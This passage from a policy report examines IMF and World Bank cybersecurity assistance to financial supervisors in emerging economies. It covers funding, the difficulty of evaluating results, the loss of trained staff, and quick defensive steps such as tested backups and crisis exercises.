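The May warning has so far had little visible effect on funding. In Bangkok, ten partners promised the IMF more than $100 million, but that money is for capacity development on all subjects. Reuters' report in Al-Monitor on the ministers' statement mentions no promise on cybersecurity. AsiaOne reports that the Bangkok Blueprint on fraud is not formal IMF or World Bank policy guidance, and mentions no money for carrying it out. The IMF could still have moved funds to cyber work within its existing budget without announcing it.

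Since its May 2026 warning, the IMF has continued to offer courses and advice similar to those it offered before. *Cyber Security*, from CCAMTAC, the IMF's centre for the Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia, proposes a five-day workshop with a simulated attack, to be held in April 2027, eleven months after the warning. In October 2026, Ignite News' *Cybersecurity standards must be enhanced as financial services go digital* reported that the IMF had called for stronger standards as Guyana modernises its payments.

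World Bank project loans can cover equipment and software, which IMF missions do not provide. In 2021 the World Bank also set up a cybersecurity trust fund with Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The fund covers national cybersecurity in general, so banks and payment systems compete with hospitals and ministries for its support.

Regional bodies are smaller but can be closer to the institutions that need help. CEF's *Strengthening Cybersecurity and IT Risk Management in Central Banks* describes a free three-day workshop on central banks' own systems, in Ljubljana in December 2026. In 2021 the African Development Bank announced a $2 million grant for a centre in Dakar to help smaller financial institutions with cybersecurity. Unlike training for a supervisor, a shared service of this kind could monitor alerts overnight for 20 lenders that could not afford their own night shifts.

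### Evidence that it works

Neither Ravikumar nor Gaidosch and colleagues show that assistance has led to fewer or less damaging attacks. Preparedness scores rose between 2021 and 2023, but the countries that asked for help may already have been determined to improve. In 2022, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office judged the Fund's capacity development broadly effective. That review covered the whole programme, most of which concerns subjects such as taxes and statistics, so it is weak evidence about cybersecurity.

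A good evaluation would be difficult, partly because assistance often improves reporting. If a country has 100 incidents a year, its supervisor might learn of only 20. Suppose that with assistance, incidents fall to 70 and the supervisor learns of 60% of them, or 42. The official count would more than double even though there were fewer incidents.

Counting only severe attacks, which are hard to hide, creates another problem, because they are so rare that the results of even a very effective programme could be mistaken for chance. Suppose such an attack hits 4% of countries each year and assistance halves that rate. Over four years, 50 countries without assistance would suffer about eight attacks, and 50 with it about four. If assistance had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap of four or more, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

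Evaluators could measure something more frequent, such as the number of banks' internet-facing servers with known flaws, which specialists can count by scanning from outside without relying on anyone's reports. If the IMF helped some countries this year and others in two years' time, comparing unpatched servers in the two groups would help show whether the support worked, especially if the order were random. Repeated exercises could measure how well banks recover, which scans cannot, by timing how long they take to report an attack and restore a service.

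For now, the case for assistance rests on reasoning and on intermediate results like Georgia's new rules. That is enough to justify a programme that probably costs a few million dollars a year, since preventing one theft like the one at Bangladesh Bank would save enough to fund it for many years. It would only weakly support spending a hundred times as much in the same way.

### Staff who leave

Supervisors who learn about cybersecurity become valuable to banks, which can pay them more. If an authority trains h specialists a year and a share q of its specialists leave each year, their number eventually settles at:

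N = h / q

If an authority trains two specialists a year and a quarter of its specialists leave each year, its total eventually levels off at eight. If half leave each year, it levels off at four. Keeping people for longer can thus add as many specialists as doubling the number of courses. An authority could pay specialists more than other staff, though civil service rules may prevent this, or ask those who attend an expensive course to stay for two years.

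When a supervisor leaves for a local bank, the authority loses her skills but the country keeps them, and she may end up fixing the problems she used to write about. If she moves to London or Dubai, the country loses her skills too. In both cases, the manual she worked from stays behind. Small authorities suffer most from departures because their teams may have only two people.

### What still helps when help is slow

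A mission takes months to arrange and its recommendations take years to carry out, while attackers can have an exploit within days. The IMF can therefore help a country prepare for flaws that nobody has found yet, but not respond to a particular one. Some preparations are much quicker than others. If a bank starts testing its backups in three months, they can protect it for 57 of the next 60 months, while a regulation that takes three years to draft, discuss and phase in can protect it for only 24.

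Banks and supervisors can act fastest with measures that their existing powers already allow, such as transfer limits, a second approver for large payments, and removing unneeded servers from the internet. None of these depends on knowing how an attacker will get in, so they remain useful as exploits get faster. Gaidosch and colleagues recommend keeping at least two copies of critical data in separate places, and suggest that banks consider unalterable copies, which ransomware cannot destroy. Banks should also practise restoring the data. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, sends its findings to national computer emergency teams for free, but a country benefits only if someone reads them and alerts the affected bank.

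Regulation is still worth starting now because without it, a bank can refuse the quicker measures or drop them when they become inconvenient, and some supervisors need a new law before they can inspect a provider. One-off tests and briefings on current threats lose their value much sooner than regulation does. A clean test result from March may mean little in September if the bank has since changed its systems or researchers have found new flaws.

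Crisis exercises are a good use of a short visit. The organisers choose a scenario, such as a payment provider failing on the morning civil servants are paid, and officials and banks decide hour by hour what they would do. Gaidosch and colleagues advise labelling every message clearly as part of the exercise, so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack, and warn against rewarding participants for appearing to pass. Most EMDEs have not yet held a crisis exercise. The IMF has run several and found significant weaknesses every time, including in how authorities communicate during a crisis and how banks report incidents. Correcting some of these weaknesses requires a new law, but an authority can update its list of emergency telephone numbers the same day.
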